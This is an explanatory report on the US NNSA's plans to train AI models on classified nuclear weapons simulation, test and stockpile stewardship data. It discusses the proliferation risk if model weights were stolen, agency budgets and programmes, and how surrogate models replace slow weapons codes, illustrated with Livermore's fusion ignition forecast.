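# Proliferation risk from AI models trained on nuclear weapons simulation and stockpile stewardship data

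## What are stockpile stewardship data, and what kinds of AI model learn from them?

Stockpile stewardship is the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) programme for keeping US nuclear warheads safe and reliable without nuclear explosive tests. NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) that designs, produces and maintains the warheads. In place of explosive tests, its scientists simulate warheads on supercomputers, carry out experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and inspect weapons and their parts for signs of ageing. This work and the decades of testing before it have produced a very large body of secret data, and NNSA now wants to train AI models on it.

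A trained model is stored as a file of *weights*, the learned numbers it uses to turn a question into an answer. Anyone who has the file can run the model. If the model was trained on secret data, the weights may contain some of the secret information.

### Why simulation took the place of testing

Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016) write in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* that at the height of the Cold War the United States had more than 30,000 warheads and conducted about one nuclear test explosion a week. A test was the final check on both a warhead and the skill of its designers. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium on testing. President Clinton extended it, and in July 1993 he told DOE to find ways other than testing to stay confident that the weapons would work.

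Reis, then the DOE official in charge of defence programmes, chaired the group that worked out how to do this. Its members came from the three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design warheads, and Sandia, which concentrates on weapons engineering. They proposed to understand the explosive process well enough to find and correct any fault in an ageing warhead by calculation, and to check the calculations with new experimental machines. The computing was the daunting part. Materials were ageing and the last designers with test experience were nearing retirement, so in 1993 the planners gave themselves ten years to develop computers 10,000 times as fast as the best of the day. The programme they set up for this is now called Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC). It builds the *weapons codes*, large physics programs that simulate how a warhead or one of its parts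 behaves, and runs the supercomputers they need.

Many people doubted that this would work. In 1999 Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch wrote to the Senate that nobody had made the scientific case for doing without tests over the long term, and the Senate declined to ratify the treaty banning them. Reis and colleagues think that later results answered the doubters. A former NNSA chief scientist goes further in NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, arguing that the country understands its weapons better today than explosive testing ever allowed. These people built and managed the programme, so their views should be treated with some caution. Still, for three decades the government has relied on simulation, experiment and inspection to report to the president each year on the state of the arsenal. The formal judgement that a warhead will work as required, made without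 a nuclear test, is called *certification*.

Recent political decisions have unsettled this arrangement. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the start of nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that it was unclear whether this meant explosions or missile flights. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) found no line for nuclear testing in the April 2026 budget request, and the underground blast in Nevada that NNSA (2026) announced in September used chemical explosives. The larger change is in NNSA's mission. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) already described a shift from decades of studying old weapons to the timely delivery of modernised ones. Williams (2026), the NNSA administrator, told Congress that the agency would no longer be "defined solely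 as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on weapons production. The data gathered to maintain old warheads are therefore also data for designing new ones.

### Five kinds of data

Much of this material is *Restricted Data*, the legal category for secret information on nuclear weapon design, special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. The data keep this label when they move to new systems. For example, NNSA (2026) named the cloud environment it set up with Amazon Web Services in June 2026 "Secret/Restricted Data". The category covers very different kinds of information, and a thief would learn something different from each.

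**Records of past nuclear tests.** The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear explosive tests. Many of the records are in the classified library at Los Alamos. The library holds tens of millions of documents, films, photographs and other items on the creation and testing of nuclear weapons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2024). One of the library's managers said that "today's stockpile depends upon it" (Snead, *Archives for the future*, 2026).

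These records show what happened when someone built and detonated a particular device, so a foreign designer could check a home-made simulation against them. However, the former chief scientist writing for NTI notes that the tests mostly used special instrumented devices instead of the exact weapons in service, that designers usually planned them to succeed, and that a test could show whether something worked while revealing little about why. Alabama Public Radio (2017) also reported that when the Livermore physicist Greg Spriggs and a team of archivists digitised decaying films of early tests, they found errors in the explosive yields that earlier analysts had read from the images, which made the films more useful than the old figures.

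**Results of non-nuclear experiments.** Reis and colleagues describe several types of non-nuclear experiment. In some, researchers implode a harmless stand-in for plutonium and photograph it with X-rays. In subcritical experiments, they use real plutonium in amounts too small to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In others, giant lasers squeeze tiny capsules of fusion fuel. These data accumulate slowly. According to NNSA's 2024 plan, one plutonium facility in Nevada completed 193 shots in its first twenty years. The data are scarce enough that the laboratories trade them. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Voyage of discoveries* (2021) lists among the laboratory's new acquisitions the classified records of a series of Livermore experiments from the 1990s, which only Livermore had previously held.

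From the results of stockpile stewardship experiments, an outsider would learn more about how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat than about any particular warhead. Scientists publish much of the fusion work openly, but less of the plutonium work, since few countries could repeat those experiments.

**Outputs of weapons codes.** Each run of a weapons code pairs a description of a design with a prediction of how that design would behave. Machine learning models train mostly on this data because the laboratories can always produce more of it. NNSA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (2023) estimates that a model of adequate quality typically needs tens of thousands to millions of training examples. The thousand or so nuclear tests, each recorded differently, cannot provide that many, and the strategy concludes that simulation data must fill the gap.

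An outsider would learn about only one design from a single simulation output. A large collection would reveal more than the same outputs viewed separately, because it would show which design choices matter, how much they matter, and where a design stops working. If tests were planned to succeed, the test record largely lacks information about where designs stop working, but simulations can also cover designs that are expected to fail.

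With a copy of a weapons code, an outsider could simulate designs that Americans never considered. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) notes that extensive testing has calibrated the stewardship simulations, so the copy would also contain corrections based on real explosions. But the code is useful only with suitable inputs, a powerful computer and people who can tell when its answer is wrong. An earlier National Academies report on NNSA's future computing needs mentions single calculations that would take weeks or months even on an exascale supercomputer, the fastest class of machine.

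**Design, production and inspection documents.** Los Alamos National Laboratory's *National Security Research Center*, a short description of the library of that name, lists more than 75 years of research, designs, procedures and reports. In *Fetching for knowledge*, Bartman (2026) adds that the laboratory's files include papers from Rocky Flats, the closed Colorado plant that made most of the country's plutonium cores. The most important production document is the "product definition", the specification that a designer gives to a factory. Sandia Lab News (2026) describes a project for an AI assistant that would check product definitions for mistakes and missing entries.

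A thief could use these documents more easily than anything else on the list, just by reading them. They record how people made the parts, what went wrong and how they fixed it. Inspection reports would also interest a government that already has nuclear weapons, since they describe faults found in American warheads.

### Four kinds of model

AI systems can be given all five kinds of data. Some models train on the data, which changes their weights. Others only receive it as input when answering, which leaves their weights unchanged.

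**Surrogate models** are the oldest and most established kind. Engineers run a code many times, then train a model to predict the outputs from the inputs, so that it can replace the code with a tiny fraction of the computing. The Department of Energy's *AI* overview describes surrogates as "dramatically speeding up" stockpile simulations. A surrogate for a weapons code learns from secret data and usually little else. Its weights encode, in compressed form, the code's predictions across the range of designs the engineers chose.

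**Physics foundation models** learn from much broader data. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on varied data and then adapt to many tasks. In physics, the data are simulations of many processes, such as turbulence or the flow of radiation, which all obey equations relating change in space to change in time. Soares, Vital Brazil and colleagues built one at IBM and found that it carried over well from one area of physics to another (*Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains*, 2025). Los Alamos's internal research fund supported *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026), which studies how well such models adapt to materials under violent stress.

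A model like this can start out entirely public. It becomes sensitive when someone continues its training on classified simulations or experiments, a step called *fine-tuning*. The resulting weights mix open and secret physics, and nobody has a ready way to separate them.

**Language models fine-tuned on classified text** go through the same step with documents. Among its example activities planned for the next year, NNSA's 2023 strategy listed tuning foundation models on classified data to make a "knowledge assistant" for weapons designers, which would help new recruits learn what their predecessors had done. The closest publicly known model is Chandler, which the three laboratories trained together. insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* reported on it in December 2025. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* explains the method,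 known as federated learning. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own documents, which never leave the laboratory. Software then collects the three sets of weights, averages them, and sends the average back for another round.

Sandia's account presents this scheme as a way of protecting data, and it does protect data between laboratories. But the weights also need protecting, because the scheme only works if they transfer what a model learned from the data at one site to another, and anyone who stole them would get that learning too. The team says it is still working to ensure that the model will not memorise or reproduce the laboratories' data.

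The article does not describe Chandler's training data as classified. *When AI meets fusion* (Gibson, 2026) also does not describe as classified the 1.3 million documents on laser fusion that went into Prospero, a language model that Los Alamos trained and fine-tuned with the chipmaker NVIDIA. So neither model is proof that a model with weapon secrets in its weights exists. However, NNSA clearly intends to train models on classified data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the ASC office, says in the article on Chandler that NNSA will need to be able to train models on its classified data and keep retraining them over the long term.

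**Language models that retrieve documents or run codes** do so without changing their weights. The clearest example is Terrier, a chatbot on the Los Alamos classified network. According to Bartman, it answers a weapons researcher's question by searching more than two million documents and returning results from the relevant ones, a process called *retrieval*. In *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI*, Ham (2026) calls the system "permission-aware", meaning that it has to respect each user's clearance and need to know. This is feasible because each document remains separate and has its own access rules, unlike text that a model has absorbed in training.

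Someone who copied only the language model behind such a system would get no warhead data. The secrets are in the document store, the index, and the summaries and keywords that Terrier's software writes for each file, all of which need the usual safeguards. Similarly, NNSA (2025) reported that commercial models, including OpenAI's, were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network. Merely running a model there does not put secrets into it, but training it further there would.

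Agents complicate this picture a little. An agent is a language model that can operate other software. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents built at Livermore to design fuel capsules for fusion energy. The agents take a goal in plain English, set up and run a physics code, train a surrogate on the results, and use the surrogate to decide what to try next. This doesn't change the language model's weights, but the surrogate is a new set of weights. If agents did the same with a weapons code, they would produce sensitive models as a by-product of routine work, perhaps many of them, and someone would have to keep track of them.

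### What is at stake

One reason to train these models is that surrogates let designers examine far more options than the codes alone could cover. Another is that models trained on the documents could pass on what retired staff knew. Jennifer Roos, who leads the technical work on Terrier, told Bartman that most of the people who created the laboratory's eighty years of information are gone.

However, a model could be copied. The National Academies list model stealing among the security risks of foundation models. They also ask, in a chapter on DOE's uses for these models, whether secure training methods can mathematically guarantee that sensitive information will not leak. They warn that without such a guarantee, some types of model may be incompatible with DOE's mission.

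The harm from a copy of the model would depend on who receives it. *Horizontal proliferation* is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that have none, and *vertical proliferation* is the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. A surrogate that refines an advanced design might be of little use to a country still struggling to obtain plutonium, but of considerable use to one with a working arsenal and a test moratorium of its own. The models could also contribute to vertical proliferation without being stolen, since the United States could use them to design new warheads faster. The question is therefore what NNSA gains by training a model on these data, beyond what the codes and a good search tool provide, and what another state would gain from a copy.

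## What has the NNSA said it will do with AI?

NNSA has planned to train AI on weapons data since at least 2023, when its ASC programme published the *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*. Since then the agency has put a commercial language model on a classified supercomputer, joined a presidential AI programme, and asked companies how they would train models in classified settings. Some of this work is already running, but much more is only proposed, and officials have often been vague about which is which.

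### The 2023 strategy

NNSA wrote the strategy with help from staff at all three weapons laboratories, after a few years of exploratory machine learning projects. It saw uses for AI at every stage of a warhead's life: discovering materials, exploring designs, making and certifying parts, and inspecting weapons in service. One objective was to help the weapons complex design future warheads faster, so the interest in new designs predates the present administration. NNSA also expected a sustained programme to help it outpace competitor nations' programmes.

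The agency chose four areas for investment. It would test AI on real weapons problems with the designers, factory staff and analysts who face them. It would fund research into methods, because commercial AI is trained on internet-sized datasets for uses where mistakes are tolerable, while NNSA has few full-scale experiments and very little room for error. It would build the hardware and software to store data and move it between sites. It would also hire and train people who understand both machine learning and weapons.

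NNSA's plans for its data infrastructure have the most direct bearing on proliferation. Each site would keep its own data and set its own security rules, and common software would let people elsewhere in the complex use the data. To train models, the sites could either copy data to each other over upgraded networks or send the computation to where the data were stored. NNSA also expected to retrain its models often, as new simulations and experiments came in. The plan therefore implied many models in many versions, each with its own file of weights to protect.

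Two passages in the strategy concern language models. In one, NNSA proposed foundation models "extended with a corpus of classified nuclear weapons data" to help find the causes of defects. When inspectors discover a fault in a warhead, staff have to find its cause and write a formal report. The models would read the technical documents, compare the inspection data with a simulated copy of the part, and draft summaries. "Extended" could mean either fine-tuning or retrieval.

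The other passage, the plan for the designers' knowledge assistant, is clearer because it refers to *tuning* the models. NNSA scheduled that work for fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024.

NNSA wrote that until it could check and explain what its AI models do, in high-consequence decisions it would have to limit them to validated solutions or keep a human in the loop. It also warned that the need to protect its data would make it hard to rely entirely on open or commercial products. But its Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) program could not match industry's spending, so it planned to retrain or rebuild commercial tools for its own purposes. It would also write open practice problems that resemble the real ones, so that outsiders could help without seeing secrets.

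### OpenAI's model on Venado

In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers). Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year, and researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share it.

The laboratory listed plutonium ageing and safeguards against biological threats among Venado's subjects. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, said the agency was using its computing power to bring AI into analysing diagnostic data, designing experiments and running its facilities. These statements are not very specific, but they describe an actual deployment, which Los Alamos's director said was the first of its kind for OpenAI's reasoning models on such a government computer.

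Running the model on Venado's own processors required putting a copy of OpenAI's weights on the classified network. The announcement does not mention training o3 on laboratory data, the step that could put secrets into those weights.

### The Genesis order and NNSA's request to industry

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). He told the Secretary of Energy to build a platform that joins DOE's supercomputers, cloud computing and federal scientific data. Scientists would use it to train foundation models and build agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

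The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project but does not mention nuclear weapons as a field of work. Its six priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and microelectronics. The order includes weapons indirectly, since it counts "production plants, and national security sites" among the mission's resources, and DOE, which leads the mission, includes NNSA.

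The order sets access controls for the mission's models as well as its datasets and computers. Outside partners who use any of these must comply with classification and export-control rules. The Secretary must set up strict vetting and draw up standard agreements for sharing models with partners. The order has no specific rule for models trained on warhead data.

NNSA (2025) responded within a week, on 1 December, with a request for information titled "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". Agencies use such requests to learn what the market can offer before deciding what to buy, so this one did not commit NNSA to anything. In the announcement, NNSA gave the mission a purpose that the order had not spelled out, "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines", along with better work against proliferation. It invited AI developers, cloud companies, think tanks and universities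 to reply by 23 January 2026. It said it wanted partners to help develop "self-improving AI models" for advanced physics and engineering, but did not define that term.

According to the summary in *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025), on the contract-listing site HigherGov, NNSA asked what companies had, or planned to have, for fine-tuning, training and running models in classified settings. It asked how AI could work with its existing classified supercomputers, how to anonymise sensitive data, and how partners should govern the data they share. It also asked how to combine general-purpose AI with specialised models, using NNSA's own data.

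Where the weapons information would be stored depends on what "combine" means. NNSA could fine-tune a general model on weapons data, which would put broad scientific ability and secret knowledge into one file. Or it could leave the general model unchanged and have it call a separate surrogate that holds the weapons information. HigherGov's summary fits either approach.

In a separate request for the whole department, the Department of Energy (2025) asked more directly whether general-purpose language and reasoning models would be fine-tuned on DOE's data, and whether this could be done through companies' existing interfaces. Fine-tuning through a company's interface normally means sending the training data to the company's computers. That may be acceptable for open energy research but is out of the question for warhead designs, which is probably why NNSA asked its own questions about classified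 settings.

### Two lists of challenges

The Genesis order required the Department of Energy (DOE) to name at least 20 scientific challenges that AI might help solve. The department published 26 in February 2026 (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026). Eight of the challenges in DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* are NNSA work. Three deal with nuclear threats from others: detecting proliferation, responding to emergencies, and tracing nuclear material to its source. The other five concern the American arsenal and the sites that support it.

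The order also called for an expanded list with ideas from other agencies. That list is the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, an undated document in which more than 15 agencies set out 33 challenges. It describes the weapons work differently.

| Department of Energy, 26 challenges | Department of Energy, 33 challenges |
|---|---|
| No heading for weapon design alone | Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems |
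| Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence | Part of a broader heading on experiments, design, production and deterrence |
| Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities | Part of the same broader heading |
| Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research | No heading of its own |
| Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety | No heading of its own |
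| Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence | Kept |

The new weapon-design challenge is a joint project of DOE and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. It covers conventional as well as nuclear weapons. Designers now spend much of their time turning military requirements into simulation settings, dividing the shape of each part into a mesh of small cells so the code can calculate what happens in each one, choosing the most informative physical tests, and sorting through the results. The two departments want AI agents to do much of this work. Designers, physicists and engineers would supervise through software that coordinates the agents, records their choices and lets people correct them.

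The departments promise that this will cut the development of weapon components and systems "from years to months". They give no baseline, no milestones, and no example of a weapon or part for which AI has already done it. The ambition isn't entirely new. DOE's earlier list proposed a "nuclear security enterprise twin", a linked set of surrogates, simulated factories and AI agents that would improve a design and its manufacture together. The twin was also supposed to deliver new weapons in a fraction of the usual time. The later list adds a military partner, a bolder promise, and a heading that explicitly names weapon design.

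NNSA's other timetables are much slower. Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, told a House subcommittee in April that production of the W93, a new submarine warhead, would start in the mid-2030s. A special team for urgent needs aims to demonstrate new systems within two years and deliver something usable in another two. Williams also said that the production sites lack the capacity for their current work, and that decades of underinvestment had left some capabilities degraded or lost. Even if AI cut a design cycle to a few months, factories would still have to build the weapon, and the challenge lists large metal castings and forgings as a bottleneck. AI might therefore shorten some design steps from "years to months" but change a warhead's delivery date by much less.

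The planned work extends beyond warhead design. Both lists include a proposal for AI agents to devise and test new ways of purifying plutonium and pass only the best options to scientists. DOE expects this to cut the process from months to days. A model that became good at this would contain knowledge about producing nuclear material, and a state early in a weapons program might value that knowledge most.

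### Turning paper records into data for simulation

The proposal that matters most for a study of proliferation may be "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research". The Department of Energy describes an archive that covers more than eight decades of classified experiments and weapon tests, as well as unclassified nuclear research. Much of it exists only as handwritten notes, print and photographs.

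DOE wants to build a chain of AI tools to convert reports, photographs and drawings into what it calls "searchable, simulation-ready datasets". Text-recognition software would read the reports, and vision models would interpret the photographs and drawings. Other tools would extract facts and measurements, infer three-dimensional shapes from flat drawings, and turn those shapes into meshes. The software would then link each record to the results of the historical tests.

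Searchable records help a person find a document, as Terrier already does at Los Alamos. Simulation-ready records would also let a scientist load an old design into a modern code, run it, and compare the prediction with the actual result. Machine learning also needs these matched pairs of design and outcome, and even a small number of them could correct a model trained mostly on simulations.

DOE has good reasons to want this, since paper and film decay. The department expects the tools to cut the labour of manual cataloguing by a factor of about ten, and it mentions safety and treaty verification among the uses. But the finished dataset would also save a thief some of that labour. Someone who steals it doesn't have to work out which old reports matter, read bad handwriting, reconcile conflicting figures or rebuild the geometry by hand.

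The plan also differs from the 2023 strategy on where to store the data. In 2023, NNSA preferred to leave data spread across its sites. DOE now proposes a "secure centralized archive" with access controls that work across classification levels. A central archive may be easier to guard and audit, but a thief could also take more at once.

In its later list, the Department of Energy no longer gives this project its own heading and doesn't state why. It keeps the aim as part of the broader deterrence challenge, where it proposes agents that would turn historical stockpile information into advice on design trade-offs, while weapons professionals remain responsible for the important judgements. This links the archive to new designs more directly than the first list did.

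### Money, machines and awards

In the same April testimony, Williams told Congress that NNSA would use its supercomputers under the Genesis Mission to discover and manufacture new materials and weapons designs faster. He asked for $910 million for ASC in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The whole request for Weapons Activities, the account that pays for the warheads and the sites that make them, was $27.4 billion.

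The Department of Energy labels only a small part of the Weapons Activities account as AI. Its *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists every DOE office's AI spending, including purchases of commercial tools as well as research. Weapons Activities received $118.3 million for AI in fiscal 2025 and $219.8 million in 2026. For 2027 the department requested $161.6 million, about a quarter less than the year before and roughly 0.6 per cent of the account. The figures for NNSA as a whole in the same three years were $175.6 million, $282.6 million and $224.7 million.

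That decrease seems inconsistent with the talk of transformation, and DOE doesn't explain it. The table may leave out some AI funding. Congress had separately given DOE money in 2026 for cloud computing and self-improving AI models, and ordinary supercomputer spending supports AI without being labeled as AI spending. DOE also requested $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing, outside NNSA, to pay for AI supercomputers and the Genesis Mission.

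The budget text is one of the few official signs that NNSA's own projects have moved past planning. The 2027 money would pay for a second year of pilot projects called "AI for Nuclear Security". NNSA would extend, harden and validate what the pilots have produced, buy hardware for them, and move several into "early production use". That phrase probably has its software meaning of routine use rather than trials, though it could also refer to weapons production. The Department of Energy does not name the pilots or describe their training data in this summary.

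The same document includes money to study the danger. NNSA's nonproliferation office is developing a repeatable way to assess how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability and how it affects threats to information security. The document describes this work in a single sentence, so it is hard to tell whether the assessments will cover models that NNSA has trained.

Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reported in late November that both chambers had rejected the $1.2 billion request. A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. The department and its laboratories are working at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap that expires on 11 December. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that funding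 was limiting its scale and that a huge effort remained to get existing datasets ready for AI. This is especially true of the eighty years of paper records.

In July 2026, NNSA set out plans for two supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with NVIDIA processors (NNSA, 2026). They will run both conventional simulations and AI agents, and NNSA expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. DOE first announced the pair in October 2025 (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*). In the July announcement, NNSA did not specify which machine will handle classified work.

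The classified Amazon cloud that NNSA opened in June 2026 is to house the agency's first Genesis workloads. The same month, NNSA presented Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that its engineers developed with AI and 3D printing (NNSA, 2026). In early July, Williams was calling for the government to buy AI faster (Jamison, 2026, *NNSA's Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission*).

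The awards since then mostly look civilian. Los Alamos and Sandia are to lead 13 Genesis projects, which *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) describes as research on fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. In October DOE announced another $159 million for second-phase projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*), but that figure does not show whether any of the money is for weapons-related work. It is also unclear whether NNSA's own request to industry has led to a contract.

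### Has NNSA trained a model on Restricted Data?

None of these plans, budgets and announcements establishes whether NNSA has trained any model's weights on Restricted Data. The 2023 strategy includes only a plan to do so and a target year. Neither o3 on Venado nor Terrier is evidence of such training, and the pilots in the budget may or may not involve it.

In December 2025, NNSA was asking companies about classified training, more than a year after it had meant to finish tuning its designers' assistant. The request could mean that the work had stalled for lack of suitable computers or software, or equally that the laboratories had built something modest and wanted something better.

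Whether the laboratories have already trained a model on classified data probably depends on the type of model. A surrogate can be small and quick to train, and the laboratories have long had classified simulation results and machines to train on. By 2023, ASC had already paid for several projects that applied machine learning to its missions. It would be surprising if nobody had trained a surrogate on classified data by now. Training a large language model on classified weapons documents is a bigger undertaking, and the only evidence for it is stated intentions. NNSA would have little reason to announce such a model, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that none exists.

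## How does a surrogate model replace a weapons code, and what does it save?

A surrogate model replaces most runs of a weapons code, but designers still need the code to produce training examples and to check the surrogate's best answers. The laboratories publish very little about how well their warhead surrogates work. However, Livermore has published a good deal about its surrogates for laser fusion, where codes are also slow and experiments scarce.

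### Building a surrogate

An engineer starts by choosing which inputs to vary and over what range. For a part that has to survive heat, the inputs might be its thickness, its material and the outside temperature. The surrogate will be reliable only within the chosen ranges. Each added input multiplies the number of possible combinations. With ten values per input, two inputs give 100 combinations and eight give 100 million.

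Running a slow code 100 million times is impractical, so the engineer spreads a much smaller number of runs across the input ranges. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual number for a fusion surrogate with eight inputs as about 30,000. On a regular grid, that would be fewer than four values per input, so the network has to estimate results across large gaps between runs.

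The engineer then runs the code at every chosen point and stores the inputs with the results. The results can include images as well as single numbers. *Scalable Topological Data Analysis and Visualization for Evaluating Data-Driven Models* (2019) describes a fusion surrogate that reproduces ordinary measurements and simulated X-ray images from several viewpoints.

Next comes training, in which software adjusts the network's weights until its predictions are close to the code's results. It measures how far off they are with a *loss function*, a formula that produces one number, with lower being better. A typical loss function for a surrogate is:

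L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ; θ) − f(xᵢ)‖² + λ (1/M) Σⱼ r(zⱼ, g(zⱼ; θ))²

Here θ stands for the network's weights and N for the number of training runs. For run i, xᵢ is the set of inputs, f(xᵢ) is the code's result and g(xᵢ; θ) is the network's prediction. The first half of the formula is the average squared error, so one error of ten units counts as much as a hundred errors of one unit.

The other half is a physics penalty. The function r measures how badly a prediction breaks a known law, and λ sets how much this matters relative to matching the code. Suppose 100 units of energy go into a part and the network predicts that 110 come out. Then r is 10, its square is 100, and with λ set to 0.1 the penalty at that point is 10. The engineer can calculate the penalty at any M inputs zⱼ, so it gives the network some guidance even where nobody has run the code. *Deep learning for physics*, a 2018 conference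 abstract, describes fusion networks with such constraints. The penalty cannot replace training runs, because a prediction can conserve energy and still be wrong.

The engineer also holds back some of the runs, perhaps a tenth, from training. If the network does much worse on these than on the runs it trained on, it has fitted the individual examples too closely and missed the general pattern.

Once a surrogate passes this test, an engineer can use it to search for designs. An optimiser, a program that looks for the best design, selects a set of inputs, gets a prediction from the surrogate, adjusts the inputs and repeats the process, perhaps a million times. The engineer then runs the full code on the few best designs. If the results differ from the surrogate's predictions, the engineer adds those runs to the training data and starts the cycle again.

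### Getting by with fewer runs

Most of the computing time goes into the simulation runs that supply the training data, and engineers have several ways to reduce it. *Multi-fidelity training* combines many runs on a coarse mesh, which are faster but less accurate, with a few on a fine mesh. An engineer can train one network, g, on the coarse results and another, d, on the difference between the coarse and fine results. The sum g(x) + d(x) then estimates the fine result for an input x.

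The difference between the coarse and fine results is often simpler than the fine result itself, so a few fine runs may be enough to learn it. For example, 10,000 coarse runs of six minutes each and 200 fine runs of an hour each take 1,200 hours in total, while 10,000 fine runs would take 10,000 hours. The method works badly if the coarse code misses an important effect entirely, because the model then has to learn that effect from only the 200 fine runs.

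Engineers also use these techniques outside nuclear work. At NASA, Cornelius, Nieves Lugo and colleagues generated data at several levels of fidelity to build surrogates for an experimental aircraft. They ran more than 3,000 airflow simulations in about a week and a half on 128 graphics processors, or roughly 11 processor-hours per simulation.

*Transfer learning* takes a surrogate trained on one design and retrains it on a few runs of another. Kustowski and colleagues might have only two weeks to make a forecast for a new fusion target, too little time for another 30,000 simulations. They instead ran a few dozen, at inputs chosen mathematically to be as informative as possible, and used them to adapt the old surrogate. *Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2018) uses the technique to address differences between simulations and real experiments.

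In *active learning*, the engineer chooses the runs in batches instead of all at once. A common method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The engineer then runs the code where the networks disagree, since another run would add little where they agree, and retrains them with the new results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) describes the same loop for laboratory work, where the model is used to choose the next experiment and the result is used to improve the model.

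### What a surrogate costs

Suppose one run of a weapons code takes an hour, and a surrogate needs 10,000 of those runs for training but then produces results 1,000 times faster.

| Number of queries | Code alone | Surrogate, including training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 hours | 10,001 hours |
| 10,000 | 10,000 hours | 10,010 hours |
| 100,000 | 100,000 hours | 10,100 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 hours | 11,000 hours |

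The surrogate starts to save computing time after roughly 10,000 queries, so an engineer who wants to compare only 1,000 designs would finish sooner by running the code directly. At a million queries, the surrogate cuts total computing time by a factor of about 91. Each query runs 1,000 times faster, but the training runs take up 10,000 of the 11,000 hours. Halving the training runs would therefore save 5,000 hours, while making the surrogate ten times faster would save only 900. These figures leave out the time to train the network and run final checks with the full code, which is usually small by comparison.

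The saving in waiting time can be even larger. The training runs don't depend on one another, so a supercomputer that can do 1,000 at once finishes them in ten hours. But many searches must run one step at a time, because each query depends on the previous answer. A million one-hour steps would take 114 years with the code and about six weeks with the surrogate.

The proportions are similar in Livermore's fusion work, where Kustowski and colleagues needed about a million evaluations for their statistical analysis and got them from a surrogate trained on about 30,000 simulations. With transfer learning, the next design needed dozens of new simulations instead of thousands. So a laboratory does most of the computing once, and anyone who copied the weights would skip that work.

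### The forecast of fusion ignition

At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, 192 lasers heat the inside of a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The resulting X-rays crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until some of its atoms fuse. The laboratory defines *ignition* as fusion that releases more energy than the lasers delivered. A shot in August 2021 came close, releasing 1.35 megajoules after the lasers delivered about 1.9. When the laboratory tried to repeat it, the results were extremely sensitive to small flaws in the capsule and differences in how the lasers delivered their energy.

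The Livermore team used those disappointing repeats to learn what tends to go wrong. They trained a surrogate on simulations that varied eight inputs, including how lopsided the implosion was and how much unwanted material mixed into the fuel. Then they worked backwards from each real shot, using Bayesian inference to find which combinations of flaws would explain the measurements. This statistical method starts with a range of possible explanations and gives more weight to those that fit the data. This step needed a million evaluations.

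The team used the results from the separate shots to form a general picture of how much the flaws vary. They then adapted the surrogate to the next design, which had a thicker capsule and more laser energy, and ran it with the same range of flaws. The forecast was the proportion of simulated shots that ignited.

On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fusion released 3.15, about one and a half times as much. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) gives the predicted probability of ignition as more than 70 per cent. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the exact figure, 74 per cent.

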